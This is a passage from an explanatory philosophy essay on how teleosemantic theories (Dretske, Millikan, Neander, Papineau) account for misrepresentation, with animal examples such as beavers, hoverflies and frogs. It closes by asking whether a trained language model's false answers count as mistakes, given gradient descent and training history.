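3. this dependence holds at the present time, whatever happened in the past.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but we wouldn't say that salivating means "food".

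This theory allows for much more error than Dretske's because it doesn't matter how often each animal triggers the state. The state could mean "horse" even if cows triggered it 95 times and horses only 5, as long as cows could trigger it only because horses could.

But it is unclear whether the dependence runs in only one direction. Cummins discusses mice and shrews, but his argument applies equally to horses and cows. We could break the link between an animal and the state by stopping the horse-like look from triggering the state, or by stopping the animal from having that look. The first method breaks the link for both animals, while the second breaks it only for the animal whose look we change. To get the asymmetry, Fodor has to break the horse link the first way and the cow link the second way. Cummins admits that Fodor could stipulate this, but he doubts that such a stipulation would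 explain why the state means "horse".

Some confusions don't fit the theory. People once used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which they couldn't tell apart. Their thought's link to either mineral didn't have a one-way dependence on its link to the other, so the theory doesn't let the thought mean "jadeite" or "nephrite", and has trouble letting it mean "jade". An electrode in the brain might also trigger the state directly, whether or not horses could trigger it.

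A further objection is that the cow link's dependence on the horse link needs an explanation. The obvious one, that the animal takes the cow for a horse, assumes that the state already means "horse". There may be an explanation that doesn't assume this, but until someone gives one, asymmetric dependence describes what a mistake is like without showing how a state could become capable of being mistaken.

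### Functions and the magnetic bacteria

By 1986 Dretske had given functions a larger role in his theory. In this version, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A thing can have a function that it fails to perform. For example, a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so if someone fills the tank with water, the gauge misrepresents the tank as full of fuel.

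People gave the gauge its function, though, and Dretske needed an example that didn't depend on anyone's purposes. He considered sea bacteria that can't survive in water that contains oxygen. They have internal magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so bacteria that swim north along it travel down, away from the oxygen-rich surface. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to the surface, where they die. Southern bacteria have their magnets the other way round, so if someone moves them to the North Atlantic, they swim up to the surface and die.

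Whether this is a natural case of misrepresentation depends on what the magnets have the function of indicating. If their function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, they have misrepresented it. If it is to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, they are accurate, and the bacteria die only because the field no longer leads to safe water. The evolutionary history fits both descriptions, because the magnets helped earlier bacteria find oxygen-free water by lining them up with the field. Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of error.

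The bacteria raise a different difficulty from the cows. Someone can avoid admitting an error in the cow case by adding another item to the content, and in the bacteria case by moving the content closer to the organism, from the water to the magnetic field. Philosophers call the second difficulty the problem of distal content, and it also arises for people. A person who sees a chair across the room represents the chair, which is why they can try to sit on it. But light from the chair reaches their eyes first, and a theory has to explain why their state is about the chair and not the light.

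Dretske suggested that a state can be wrong if the system has more than one way to detect the same thing. Suppose a bacterium that senses the magnetic field could also sense temperature, and either sensor could trigger a further state that makes the bacterium change direction. Deep water is usually colder, so both sensors lead it to water without oxygen. When things go well, the further state indicates the direction of oxygen-free water. It doesn't indicate the magnetic field, because changes in temperature sometimes trigger it, and it doesn't indicate temperature, because the magnetic sensor can trigger it too.

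Someone could still insist that the state represents "this field direction or that temperature". Dretske replied that a creature capable of learning can keep adding new cues, so there is no fixed list of cues for its state to represent. Only what the cues are signs of stays the same. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies. Dretske could appeal to cues the creature might have learned, but Loewer wasn't sure this would work.

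Cummins argues that having many ways of detecting something doesn't solve the disjunction problem. It can show that an animal's state isn't about light or sound, but it can't explain why the state means "mouse" rather than "mouse or shrew". Mice and shrews are both out in the world, and the animal might have many ways of detecting each.

Dretske's proposal suggests judging a system's errors partly by the cues it can use and learn. If a system applies "horse" on the basis of a single cue, and goes wrong whenever the cue appears without a horse or a horse appears without the cue, it may be accurately representing the cue. If it can use several independent cues and learn new ones, this explanation is harder to defend.

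### How learning recruits an indicator

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gives a fuller account of how a state could acquire a function without anybody assigning it. He proposes that learning connects an internal state to a movement because of what the state indicates, a process he calls recruitment.

Suppose a sparrow lives near a field where horses spill oats from their nosebags. The sparrow has an internal state that occurs only when a horse is nearby. At first the state has no particular effect on the sparrow's behaviour. But when the state occurs and the sparrow happens to fly towards the horse, it finds oats, and this strengthens the connection between the state and flying towards horses. If the state had occurred at random, acting on it would rarely have led to food, and the connection would not have formed. So the state now controls the sparrow's behaviour because it indicated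 horses, and this gives it the function of indicating horses.

Suppose, after the sparrow has learned this, a cow wanders into the field one night. The cow triggers the state, and the sparrow flies over and finds nothing. The state has failed to do what learning recruited it to do, so the sparrow has misrepresented the cow as a horse.

Fodor could object again that a cow would also have triggered the state during learning. Dretske now has a better answer than he had in 1981. First, indication depends partly on local facts. In his example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. It would stop indicating this if people started making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them. But as long as no squirrels do this, the mere fact that one could doesn't matter. Second, a cow would not have brought the sparrow any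 oats, so a link with cows could not have helped to explain why the connection formed.

The sparrow's history of rewards rules out many contents for its state, but it doesn't obviously leave only one. If cows in the field also spilled oats, "horse or cow" would explain the sparrow's learning as well as "horse" does. And since the sparrow benefits only from the oats, someone could propose that its state means "thing that spills oats". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute about rabbits that freeze when they see dogs. One side holds that the rabbits' state means "dog", because dogs are what eat rabbits, and the other that it means something more like "predator with certain features".

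In the 1988 book, Dretske also drops the requirement that a state must involve learning to have any content. Natural selection can give innate states functions, so they can misrepresent too. He still requires learning for content that can explain why an animal behaves as it does. Dropping the wider requirement brings back the problem of the bacteria, because he can no longer use learning to explain how innate states represent distant things.

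### Errors during learning and errors after it

On the 1988 account, how much a mistake matters depends on when it happens. Suppose that the sparrow's state occurs 100 times after learning and that cows cause 5 of those occurrences. The state keeps its function of indicating horses, and the sparrow is wrong five times. If the sparrow moved to a field of cows with no horses, its state could be wrong every time and still have that function, at least until further learning changed the state's effects. A high error rate after learning therefore does not show that the state isn't about horses.

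If the 5 cows had appeared while the sparrow was learning, the probability of a horse given the state would have been 0.95 during that period. The state would not have indicated horses, so learning could not have recruited it to indicate them. It may instead have indicated "horse or cow at night", in which case the sparrow is now right about cows at night.

Dretske's theory supports a limited form of the argument from failure. Errors made during learning under good conditions count against the claim that a state represents horses, but later errors do not. If a language model scores badly on a benchmark after training, the score would be weak evidence by itself that the model lacks a concept. We would have to know what the model's internal states indicated during training. It is a further question whether machine training recruits indicators at all.

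Even requiring perfect indication only during learning may demand too much. Fodor doubts that animals and people often meet this requirement, given how easily they make mistakes afterwards. Dretske can reply that the channel conditions exclude errors made in bad light or by a distracted learner. But whether a learner is distracted depends on what they are attending to, which is already a matter of content, so the reply risks the same circularity as any list of good conditions.

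Dretske sometimes writes of the "maximally indicated state", as if indication came in degrees. If it did, a state might indicate horses even if only 95 of the 100 things that caused it were horses. But "horse or cow at night" would still have a probability of 1, so if the state represented whatever it indicated best, the disjunction problem would return. To avoid this, Dretske would have to say that the state's function settles its content even though the indication was imperfect, and he never worked out such a version. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function in *Explaining Behavior* fails, though parts of the failure point towards a better theory. Millikan drops the requirement of reliable indication and looks instead at what happened when using the representation succeeded, however rarely it did.

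The requirement causes particular trouble when a system has made the same mistake from the beginning. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing is really coloured. Our experiences would then represent objects as having colours they lack, in the same way every time. Dretske's theory has difficulty allowing for this, because a state can't have indicated a colour that was never there. Mendelovici counts this as a serious objection to theories like his. If she is right, even an error a system has made consistently since it began to learn does not prove its states lack the content in question.

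## Millikan on representations that are often false

Millikan, unlike Dretske, allows a state to represent something without ever having been a reliable sign of it. She set out her theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), gave a shorter version in "Biosemantics" (1989), and later extended it to concepts.

### What a thing is for

The theory starts with purposes that needn't involve a mind, such as the heart's purpose of pumping blood. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, calls a purpose of this kind a proper function. Roughly, an item has the proper function of doing F if it meets one of two conditions:

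1. It is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy. Some of those items did F, partly because of features that the copy shares with them, and the copy exists because they did it.
2. It comes from a device that has the proper function of doing F, and the device normally does F by producing items like this one.

Hearts meet the first condition. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which kept animals alive long enough to breed, and this is partly why hearts exist today. Earlier hearts also made a thumping noise, but the noise didn't help the animals survive, so thumping isn't a function of hearts.

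The second condition covers things that have no ancestors of their own. For example, an octopus has a mechanism that hides it by producing patterns on its skin. A pattern that no octopus has ever shown before still has the function of hiding this octopus against this stretch of seabed, because the mechanism is for hiding the octopus. Millikan calls this a derived proper function.

Like Dretske's functions, proper functions can go unperformed. A can opener that won't open any can is still a can opener. Conversely, a piece of driftwood that looks exactly like an oar isn't an oar, even if someone rows with it.

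Millikan argues that definitions based on what a thing tends to do handle failure badly. If a mating display must tend to attract mates, any threshold for how strong that tendency must be looks arbitrary, and the typical display may well fail. Sperm are a more extreme case. Their purpose is to fertilise an egg, and although very few ever do, sperm exist today because of the few that succeeded (University of Houston, *Meaning Lecture 8*).

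### Normal conditions

A sperm can't fertilise an egg unless one is within reach. Having an egg within reach is one of the Normal conditions for the sperm's function, which are the conditions that explain how earlier sperm succeeded when they did. Most sperm never encounter these conditions, and Millikan capitalises "Normal" because they need not be usual.

Millikan argues against defining normal conditions as average ones. The average conditions in the universe are those of nearly empty space close to absolute zero. Restricting the average to mice doesn't solve the problem. If someone threw every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space, average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, where Amos would mainly be disposed to explode. She also rejects defining normal conditions as the best possible ones for Amos, because those include a world without cats. Defining them as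 the conditions in which his parts work properly would be circular.

Millikan instead looks at the conditions mice were in when their dispositions actually helped them survive. This partly answers the worry that any list of good conditions assumes what it is supposed to explain, because the list comes from past successes and nobody has to decide first which responses are correct. This approach assumes that we can find out which past events explain why a mechanism exists, which may be difficult in practice.

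### The beaver's splash

When a beaver notices danger, it slaps its tail on the water and nearby beavers dive for cover. In Millikan's theory, the splash is a representation. The beaver that makes it is its producer, the beavers that dive are its consumers, and the consumers determine what it means.

The first step is to find the consumers' function, which is to get themselves out of danger. The next is to consider past occasions when diving did this, and so helped beavers that dive at a splash to survive and breed. The splash means whatever it had to correspond to on those occasions for the dive to help. Diving helps only when there is danger nearby, so the splash means that there is danger nearby. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* adds that Millikan regards even this simple signal as having parts, because the time and place of the splash contribute to what it represents.

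Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) treats monkeys' alarm calls similarly. The content of a call is the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive.

Success has to come about in the Normal way. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with the dances that bees use to direct each other to nectar. A bee may follow a mistaken dance and happen to find other nectar on the way. It has collected nectar, but by luck, so its success doesn't make the dance accurate. When the system works as it did in the successes that explain it, the dance and the nectar's location match according to a rule:

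direction of the nectar from the sun = angle of the dance from the vertical

distance to the nectar = k × length of the waggling run

The constant k has to come from experiments. The rule gives content even to a dance that no bee has performed before, so a representation can have content without its own record of success.

Inside a single animal, the producer might be part of the visual system and the consumer a system that controls movement. The boundary between them is less clear, and Millikan sometimes treats them as the same system before and after the representation occurs. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, the theory requires that the two evolved together. Critics doubt that the division into producers and consumers suits anything as complicated as a vertebrate brain, where many parts both receive signals and pass them on.

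### An alarm that is usually false

Suppose that diving costs a beaver 1 unit, in lost feeding time and energy, and saves it 100 units if a predator is there. If p is the probability that there is a predator when another beaver splashes, the average result of diving is

gain = 100p − 1

Diving benefits the beaver on average whenever p, the chance that a splash signals real danger, is greater than 1 in 100. If p is 5 in 100, then 95 out of 100 splashes are false alarms. Diving every time loses the beaver 100 units but prevents a loss of 500, so the beaver is 400 units better off than if it had ignored every splash.

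A colony that makes no false alarms can do worse. Suppose the beavers in another colony face the same five predators but splash for only four of them, and never splash when there is no predator. A beaver that dives four times loses 4 and saves 400, for a gain of 396. The one missed predator harms it more than 95 false alarms would have. Other things being equal, selection would favour the nervous colony.

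The splash means danger in both colonies, because in both, diving has helped only when there was danger. But the splash is false 95 per cent of the time in one colony and never in the other, so how often a representation is false doesn't determine its content. Dretske's strict definition of indication gives a different result for the nervous colony. There p was never 1, so the splashes could not have acquired the function of indicating danger.

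Millikan's theory still requires some success. If p had always been 5 in 1,000, beavers would have lost 1,000 units by diving 1,000 times and saved only 500. Beavers that ignored the splashes would have done better, so protection from predators would not have made the habit of diving spread.

On Millikan's theory, what a splash means depends on how its consumers performed their function when they succeeded. Diving saved beavers in the nervous colony on five of the 100 occasions, and we can't explain how without mentioning the actual predators. On the other 95, there was a chance of a predator but no predator, and diving was a waste of effort. The splash therefore means that there is a predator, rather than that "there is at least a 1 per cent chance of a predator", which would make all 100 splashes true. The odds do help to explain why the habit spread, and someone who rejects Millikan's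 focus on how the consumers succeeded won't accept her conclusion.

Male hoverflies really do behave like the nervous colony. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, describes research by the biologists Collett and Land. A male hovers in one place, ready to dart after any female that flies past. Selection has favoured speed over careful checking, so he darts after pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges, and only very occasionally after a female.

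The male doesn't fly straight at his target. He turns so as to intercept it, following this rule:

turn = θ − ω/10 ± 180°

Here θ is the angle of the target's image from the centre of the male's retina, and ω is how fast the image is moving, in degrees per second. The rule suits targets about the size and speed of a female. He first sees a female at about 0.7 metres, and she flies at about 8 metres per second. He also follows the rule for dried peas and flying blocks of wood. To explain why hoverflies have this rule, we have to mention females, although only a small minority of the things they chase are females.

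Millikan uses the hoverfly to answer Kripke's sceptic. The male's past turns fit a rule for intercepting females, but they also fit countless other rules, just as someone's past sums fit quus as well as plus. He only happens to conform to those other rules, whereas he has the mechanism that controls his turns partly because earlier males met females by conforming to the interception rule. That rule is therefore a standard he can fall short of, even though it isn't expressed anywhere in him. Millikan argues that human purposes, including the purpose of adding, ultimately rest on biological purposes of this kind. This much larger claim depends on whether learning can produce new functions, since nobody's ancestors survived by adding 68 and 57.

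### Which failures count as misrepresentation

In Millikan's theory, a representation can be false most of the time, but not every wrong response is a misrepresentation. A wrong response is a misrepresentation only if a mechanism that produces or uses it exists because of past successes, and those successes depended on a condition that is now missing. Scratches that a glacier left on a grey rock might look just like the word "green", but they aren't a false description of the rock, because they have no history of use as a word.

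Suppose a wolf approaches a pond and none of the animals there gives a warning. One beaver has an ear infection, so its mechanism for detecting danger is malfunctioning. Another beaver's mechanism is intact, but past warnings depended on hearing predators, and this beaver can't hear them over a loud waterfall. Assuming that ducks have never had an alarm splash, a duck on the pond has no mechanism for giving one, and nothing in it has gone wrong.

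All of them miss wolves, so we couldn't tell them apart from a record of missed wolves. We could find out more by treating the infection or moving the healthy beaver away from the waterfall. If the beavers then splash when a wolf comes, they had the mechanism all along, but moving the duck will make no difference.

A false alarm needn't involve any malfunction. In the nervous colony, the mechanism that detects danger works as selection shaped it to work. But on 95 occasions out of 100 there is no predator, and the presence of a predator is a Normal condition for diving to do any good. A healthy animal in its usual surroundings can therefore lack Normal conditions most of the time.

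A trait can also lose its function. Penguins' flippers descend from wings that were for flying, but they are no longer for flying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions of the theory, by Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith, on which only recent selection determines a trait's function. On these versions, if all predators disappeared, the splash would still mean danger for a time, though every splash would be false. If the habit then survived for many generations for some other reason, or for none, the splash would eventually stop meaning danger.

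### A concept as a fallible ability

In *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, Millikan (2000) turns from signals to concepts, limiting herself to concepts of what she calls substances. These include individuals such as one's mother, stuffs such as milk and kinds such as mice. What we learn about a substance on one occasion often remains useful on the next. For example, someone who sees one cat eat fish can expect other cats to eat it too. We can't learn anything comparable about red squares in general, apart from what is true of red things or of squares.

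For Millikan, to have a concept of yogurt is to be able to reidentify it, which means recognising it as the same stuff again so that you can gather information about it and use what you have learned. Her reason is that knowing that yogurt is good to eat and that there is yogurt in the fridge won't help you when you're hungry unless you grasp that both facts are about the same stuff. You must also have some idea of what can be learned about the thing you have a concept of, such as that you can ask how tall your mother is but not how tall gold is.

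No one has this ability perfectly. Millikan compares it to walking, since people who are good at walking still trip. You can recognise the members of your family by their faces, voices, footsteps or handwriting, but you could make a mistake with any of these. If you demanded certainty every time, you would almost never recognise anyone, so you do better by accepting some errors, as the beavers do.

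Millikan applies this to two-year-olds who call lions and tigers "kitty". The linguist George Lakoff had given this as an example of how children's categories differ from adults'. Millikan asks how he knows that the children don't think tigers are giant house cats. If they do, "kitty" means house cat, and they are wrong about tigers. Her own mother once insisted that her father was "Uncle Albert". The name didn't refer to her father just because she applied it to him, so she was wrong by her own standards.

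Millikan explains this by distinguishing abilities from dispositions. A child who is halfway to riding a bicycle may be disposed to wobble and fall off, but the child has partly learned to ride, not fully learned a different skill. The same could be true of Smith, who never carries when he adds. He is disposed to drop the 1, but he may have partly learned addition rather than fully learned something else.

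Millikan needs an account of what makes something the ability to do one thing rather than another. *Identifying, reidentifying, and misidentifying* (1999) says that she faces a dilemma because she denies that a description in the thinker's mind links a concept to its object. Without such a description, the link seems arbitrary. But misidentification is possible only if there is a standard for when the thinker should use the concept, and an arbitrary link doesn't seem to supply one.

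She answers that the standard comes from the history of the mechanisms that form concepts. A newly hatched chick doesn't know which hen is its mother, but it has inherited a mechanism that fixes on her and makes it follow her. The chick now has the purpose of following this particular hen, though no earlier chick did. Similarly, if people have inherited a mechanism for learning to recognise faces, it can acquire the purpose of recognising one person's face, and can then fail to do so. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends this use of derived functions to explain new contents. Her account is harder to apply to concepts such as democracy or quark, because it isn't clear what an inherited mechanism for learning them would be. According to the encyclopedia, no other naturalistic theory has clearly explained these concepts either.

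People with the same concept can identify the thing in very different ways. A child identifies sugar by its taste and a chemist uses laboratory tests, but both can reidentify sugar. Millikan says that they have the same concept but different conceptions. We can also identify things through what people say. Most of us couldn't recognise the metal molybdenum if we held it, but we can recognise when someone is talking about it, and Millikan thinks this is enough for us to have the concept. She treats language as another medium through which information reaches us, as light does. In *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends* (2014), she mentions that two of her commentators would grant concepts of this kind even to computers.

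Some errors damage a concept more than others. Suppose that Tom knows a woman called Anna and waves to her sister Beth, mistaking her for Anna. He has misidentified Beth, but his thought is still about Anna. Now suppose instead that he has never realised there are two sisters, and for years has combined everything he learns about them. He believes that "she" plays the violin and lives in Leeds, when only Anna plays the violin and only Beth lives in Leeds. It is unclear which of them he is thinking about. Millikan would call his concept confused, or equivocal.

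Someone who has never encountered or heard of either sister has no concept of Anna. Tom, however, has been keeping track of someone and collecting information, but he has merged two people. If he learns that there are two sisters, he can begin to sort out what he knows. Counting his mistakes might not reveal his confusion, since he could go for years without saying anything his friends would notice was wrong. They would be more likely to notice if he drew a conclusion from facts about both women, for example that he could hear the violin played in Leeds.

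### What the frog gets wrong

A frog will snap at almost anything small and dark that moves past it, including a pellet it can't digest. Whether it has made a mistake depends on what its visual state represents. The state could represent flies, food, or anything small, dark and moving, and people who accept the same facts about frogs and their evolution disagree about which.

Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all such things in the frog's pond were flies, snapping at one was always snapping at the other, and both were equally useful. The usual reply is that selection depends on which feature caused the benefit. Hearts always both pumped and thumped, but only pumping helped animals survive.

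This reply doesn't settle the frog's case. The frog's ancestors survived because they responded to small, dark, moving things, which let them catch insects and so get food. Each step helped to cause the next, so none of them is a mere side effect like thumping. In a similar example from Neander, a gene changes an antelope's blood so that the animal takes up more oxygen, and can therefore reach higher ground, eat better grass and produce more offspring. All of these effects could belong to the gene's function.

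Millikan says that the frog's visual state represents food. The consumer of that state is the system that catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. It has done this only when there was food where the frog snapped. On her theory, a frog that responds to a pellet is therefore misrepresenting it as food, however many pellets the frog has seen.

Neander looks at the producer instead. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection could not have favoured it for doing so. She concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving, and that the frog is right about the pellet. Her theory still allows for error. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, may snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs. She argues that the state represents the object rather than the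 light coming from it because the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

Papineau's theory works best for creatures with beliefs and desires. A desire's content is the effect that led selection to favour it, and a belief's content is the condition under which acting on it would satisfy the desire. Suppose you go to the fridge because of a desire for food and some belief. The belief is that there is food in the fridge, because going there will satisfy your desire only if there is. Papineau thinks that creatures without beliefs and desires have states with no single definite content. If the frog is one of them, there may be no fact about whether it is wrong about the pellet. Bergman also argues that we should take seriously the idea that some representations really are indeterminate, and compares this to vagueness.

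The table shows how the frog's record changes with the content we assign to its state. Agar's proposal combines the visible features with food.

| Content of the frog's state | Snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet | Snaps at a small, dark, moving edible beetle | Snaps at a large hand after brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Food (Millikan) | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
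| Small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Small, dark, moving food (Agar) | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Indeterminate between food and small, dark, moving thing (Papineau's view, if frogs lack beliefs and desires) | No definite answer | Right | Wrong |

Paul Pietroski challenges Millikan's view with an imaginary case. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so each morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks the state represents red. On Millikan's theory it represents something like "fewer snorf this way", because the state helped the kimu survive only by keeping them away from snorf. Yet if someone put a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would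 eagerly walk up to it, and they might not recognise a snorf in front of them.

Millikan accepts this result. She replies that the property a state represents needn't be the property that causes the state. Otherwise, a tortoise could never represent something as food, because it can't see that something is nutritious. Neander's theory gives the answer Pietroski wants, and Neander argues that it also fits how scientists explain vision, in which an animal represents visible features before hidden ones. But she offers the theory only for perception. She would need something more to explain how people represent things they can't see, which concepts are often about.

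Critics also say that Millikan's contents are too detailed. A fly helps a frog only if the fly isn't infected and no crow is about to eat the frog. If these conditions belonged to the content, the frog's representation would mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby", and the frog would be wrong more often than anyone thought. Gravity and oxygen raise a similar worry, since the frog needs them too. The encyclopedia draws a possible reply from Millikan's writings, that only things that Normally vary along with the representation belong to its content. This excludes gravity and oxygen, which are there whether or not the frog sees anything. It less obviously excludes infections and crows, which do come and go.

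### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp come together by chance and form an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves and talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell them apart. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's theory his heart has no function and his brain states have no content. The theory also implies that if he made the noise "fifty-four" when someone asked him for seven times eight, he would not have made a mistake.

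Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of naturalistic philosophers, who want to explain the mind in terms that fit with science. Swampman was the main reason they didn't accept teleosemantics.

The objection to the theory has to be that when it starts to rain and Swampman says so, he surely thinks something true. Everyone can agree with the theory that Swampman doesn't remember Davidson's childhood and that Davidson's wife isn't his wife. Many philosophers also accept, because of Putnam's and Burge's examples, that what people think about depends partly on things outside their heads.

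Millikan compares Swampman to fool's gold, which people who know what "gold" means can still mistake for gold because it looks the same. She offers her definition of function as a theory of what functions are, like the theory that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, so what we would be inclined to say about an imaginary case can't refute it. In the real world, nothing as complicated as Swampman's heart exists without a history of selection, so we can safely infer a function when we see such a thing. The same inference is mistaken when we imagine a heart that arose by chance.

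Dretske defends the same conclusion by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble an exact copy of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. Nobody designed this gauge to measure anything, so it hasn't failed to do anything, even though we are tempted to say that it is broken.

The comparison is convincing for gauges but less so for minds. If Swampman is physically identical to Davidson, he may well have conscious experiences. If he has an experience of red, it presumably seems to him that he is seeing something red, which already looks like a state with content. Defenders of the theory can deny that he has any experiences, as Dretske would, or say that how things seem to him can't be true or false in the usual way. Both replies have drawbacks, and people who already doubt the theory are unlikely to accept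 either.

Defining functions without reference to history also causes problems. Robert Cummins defines a part's function as what it contributes to the abilities of the system it belongs to. On this definition, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping blood. But clouds then have the function of making rain, and a heart that can't pump seems to have no function to fail at. Some philosophers reply that a part malfunctions if it works in a statistically unusual way. This is difficult to apply to sperm, because the few that fertilize an egg are the unusual ones.

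On Millikan's theory, information about a system's present state cannot by itself establish that its wrong answers are misrepresentations. Two machines could contain the same numbers and give the same answers, even though one acquired its numbers through training and the other through a random accident. Only the trained machine could be mistaken about anything, and only if training is the right kind of history to give its states a function.

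## Deciding what a trained model's states have the function of representing

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The capital is Canberra, so the answer is false. But many people believe and write that it is Sydney, so "Sydney" may also be a good prediction of what a person would write next. Someone who bets that most callers to a radio quiz will say "Sydney" hasn't made a mistake about Australia. Whether the model has made a mistake about Australia depends on what its internal states have the function of representing.

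The false sentence doesn't show what the model's states have the function of representing, because words can have meaning even if no state of the system that produced them does. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful on Millikan's theory whether or not the model has mental states. On that theory, words have proper functions of their own. People keep reproducing the word "Sydney" because it has helped them communicate about that city, and a model that reproduces it uses a word that already has this function. Its answer can therefore mean that Sydney is the capital, and be false, even if no state in the model represents Australia. The argument from failure is about concepts, so it requires a mistaken state as well as a false sentence.

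### One false answer, four standards

The states behind the answer could have at least four functions: helping to predict text, matching what people believe, satisfying the people who rate answers, or stating the truth.

Take predicting text first. Suppose that in one kind of forum post, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Sydney" 70 per cent of the time and with "Canberra" 30 per cent. Developers measure prediction by a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.3 has an average loss of

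−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

A model that gives "Sydney" 0.05 and "Canberra" 0.95 has an average loss of

−(0.7 × ln 0.05 + 0.3 × ln 0.95) ≈ 2.11

A lower loss is better, so training on these posts would make the well-informed model more like the other one.

What people write can also differ from what they believe. "The moon is made of" often continues with "cheese", though hardly anyone believes it. Raters differ from the public if they look answers up in a reference book, but reference books can be wrong too. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear about it for a while. "Warsaw" is then false but still the most likely continuation of "The capital of Poland is", and raters with last year's reference book would accept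 it.

The table shows how three answers score by each standard, assuming that most people believe the capital of Australia is Sydney and that the raters check everything in a slightly outdated book.

| Function of the model's states | "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | "The moon is made of cheese" | "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", just after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Right | Right | Right |
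| Matching what people believe | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Satisfying these raters | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Stating the truth | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The same three answers score 3 out of 3 for predicting text and 0 out of 3 for truth. We can't tell from the answers alone which row to use, just as we couldn't tell from Smith's sums whether he meant addition. Measuring how much information a state carries doesn't help either because, as *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* explains, this gives no standard by which the state could be wrong. Dretske and Millikan get the standard from history, and for a language model the relevant history is its training.

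### How gradient descent changes a network

In pretraining, the network receives a passage and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program looks up the actual next token and works out the loss. It then calculates, for each adjustable number or weight in the network, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

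new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developers choose. If the slope is 2 and η is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02. In this procedure, called gradient descent, the program makes a huge number of these adjustments, usually averaging the slope over many passages each time.

Suppose that early in training, some internal state is slightly more active after the names of countries. If strengthening this state would improve the network's predictions, gradient descent strengthens the weights that produce it and the weights through which it affects the output. The trained network then has the state because the state improved its predictions, just as animals have hearts because hearts pumped blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of teleological theories usually take functions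 to come from natural selection "or by some other similar process", so the question is whether gradient descent is similar enough.

Gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection. Natural selection needs a population whose members vary and leave different numbers of offspring, while gradient descent typically alters a single network. Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, while gradient descent calculates which small changes would help. Millikan's main condition for a proper function, that an item be a copy of earlier items that did the same thing, is hard to apply to a trained network. Calling the network at each training step a modified copy of the previous one stretches the idea of a copy.

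Her condition for derived functions fits trained models better. People keep using gradient descent because it produces networks that predict well, so the states it produces can have the function of contributing to prediction. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* traces this chain further back: gradient descent optimised the model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. A derived function can also belong to something new, like the octopus's pattern, which matters because a network's activations for a sentence nobody has written before are also new. The drawback is that the functions now depend partly on what people want from the algorithm, which may be good predictions today and a truthful assistant next year.

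Training also differs from the learning that Dretske described. His sparrow already had a state that indicated horses, and learning connected it to flying. A network starts with random weights, so training has to build the indicator while connecting it to the output. Dretske's strict definition also requires that the state never occur without a horse during learning. Text contains jokes, lies and mistakes, so a network's states are unlikely to meet this requirement. His looser idea, that learning keeps a state because of what it is a sign of, can still apply to networks.

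Reinforcement learning, which developers often use after pretraining, is closer to the sparrow's case. The model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. In pretraining, the program compares the model's prediction with existing text, and the prediction affects only the weights. Hartog (2026), in *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions*, argues that a process creates standards of performance only if it favours some behaviour over alternatives because of its consequences. Reinforcement learning seems to meet this condition, but pretraining meets it only if a lower loss counts as a consequence. Philosophers haven't settled whether AI models undergo selection "in the proper sense", a question raised in the announcement of the University of Copenhagen's *Workshop on Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, planned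 for November 2026.

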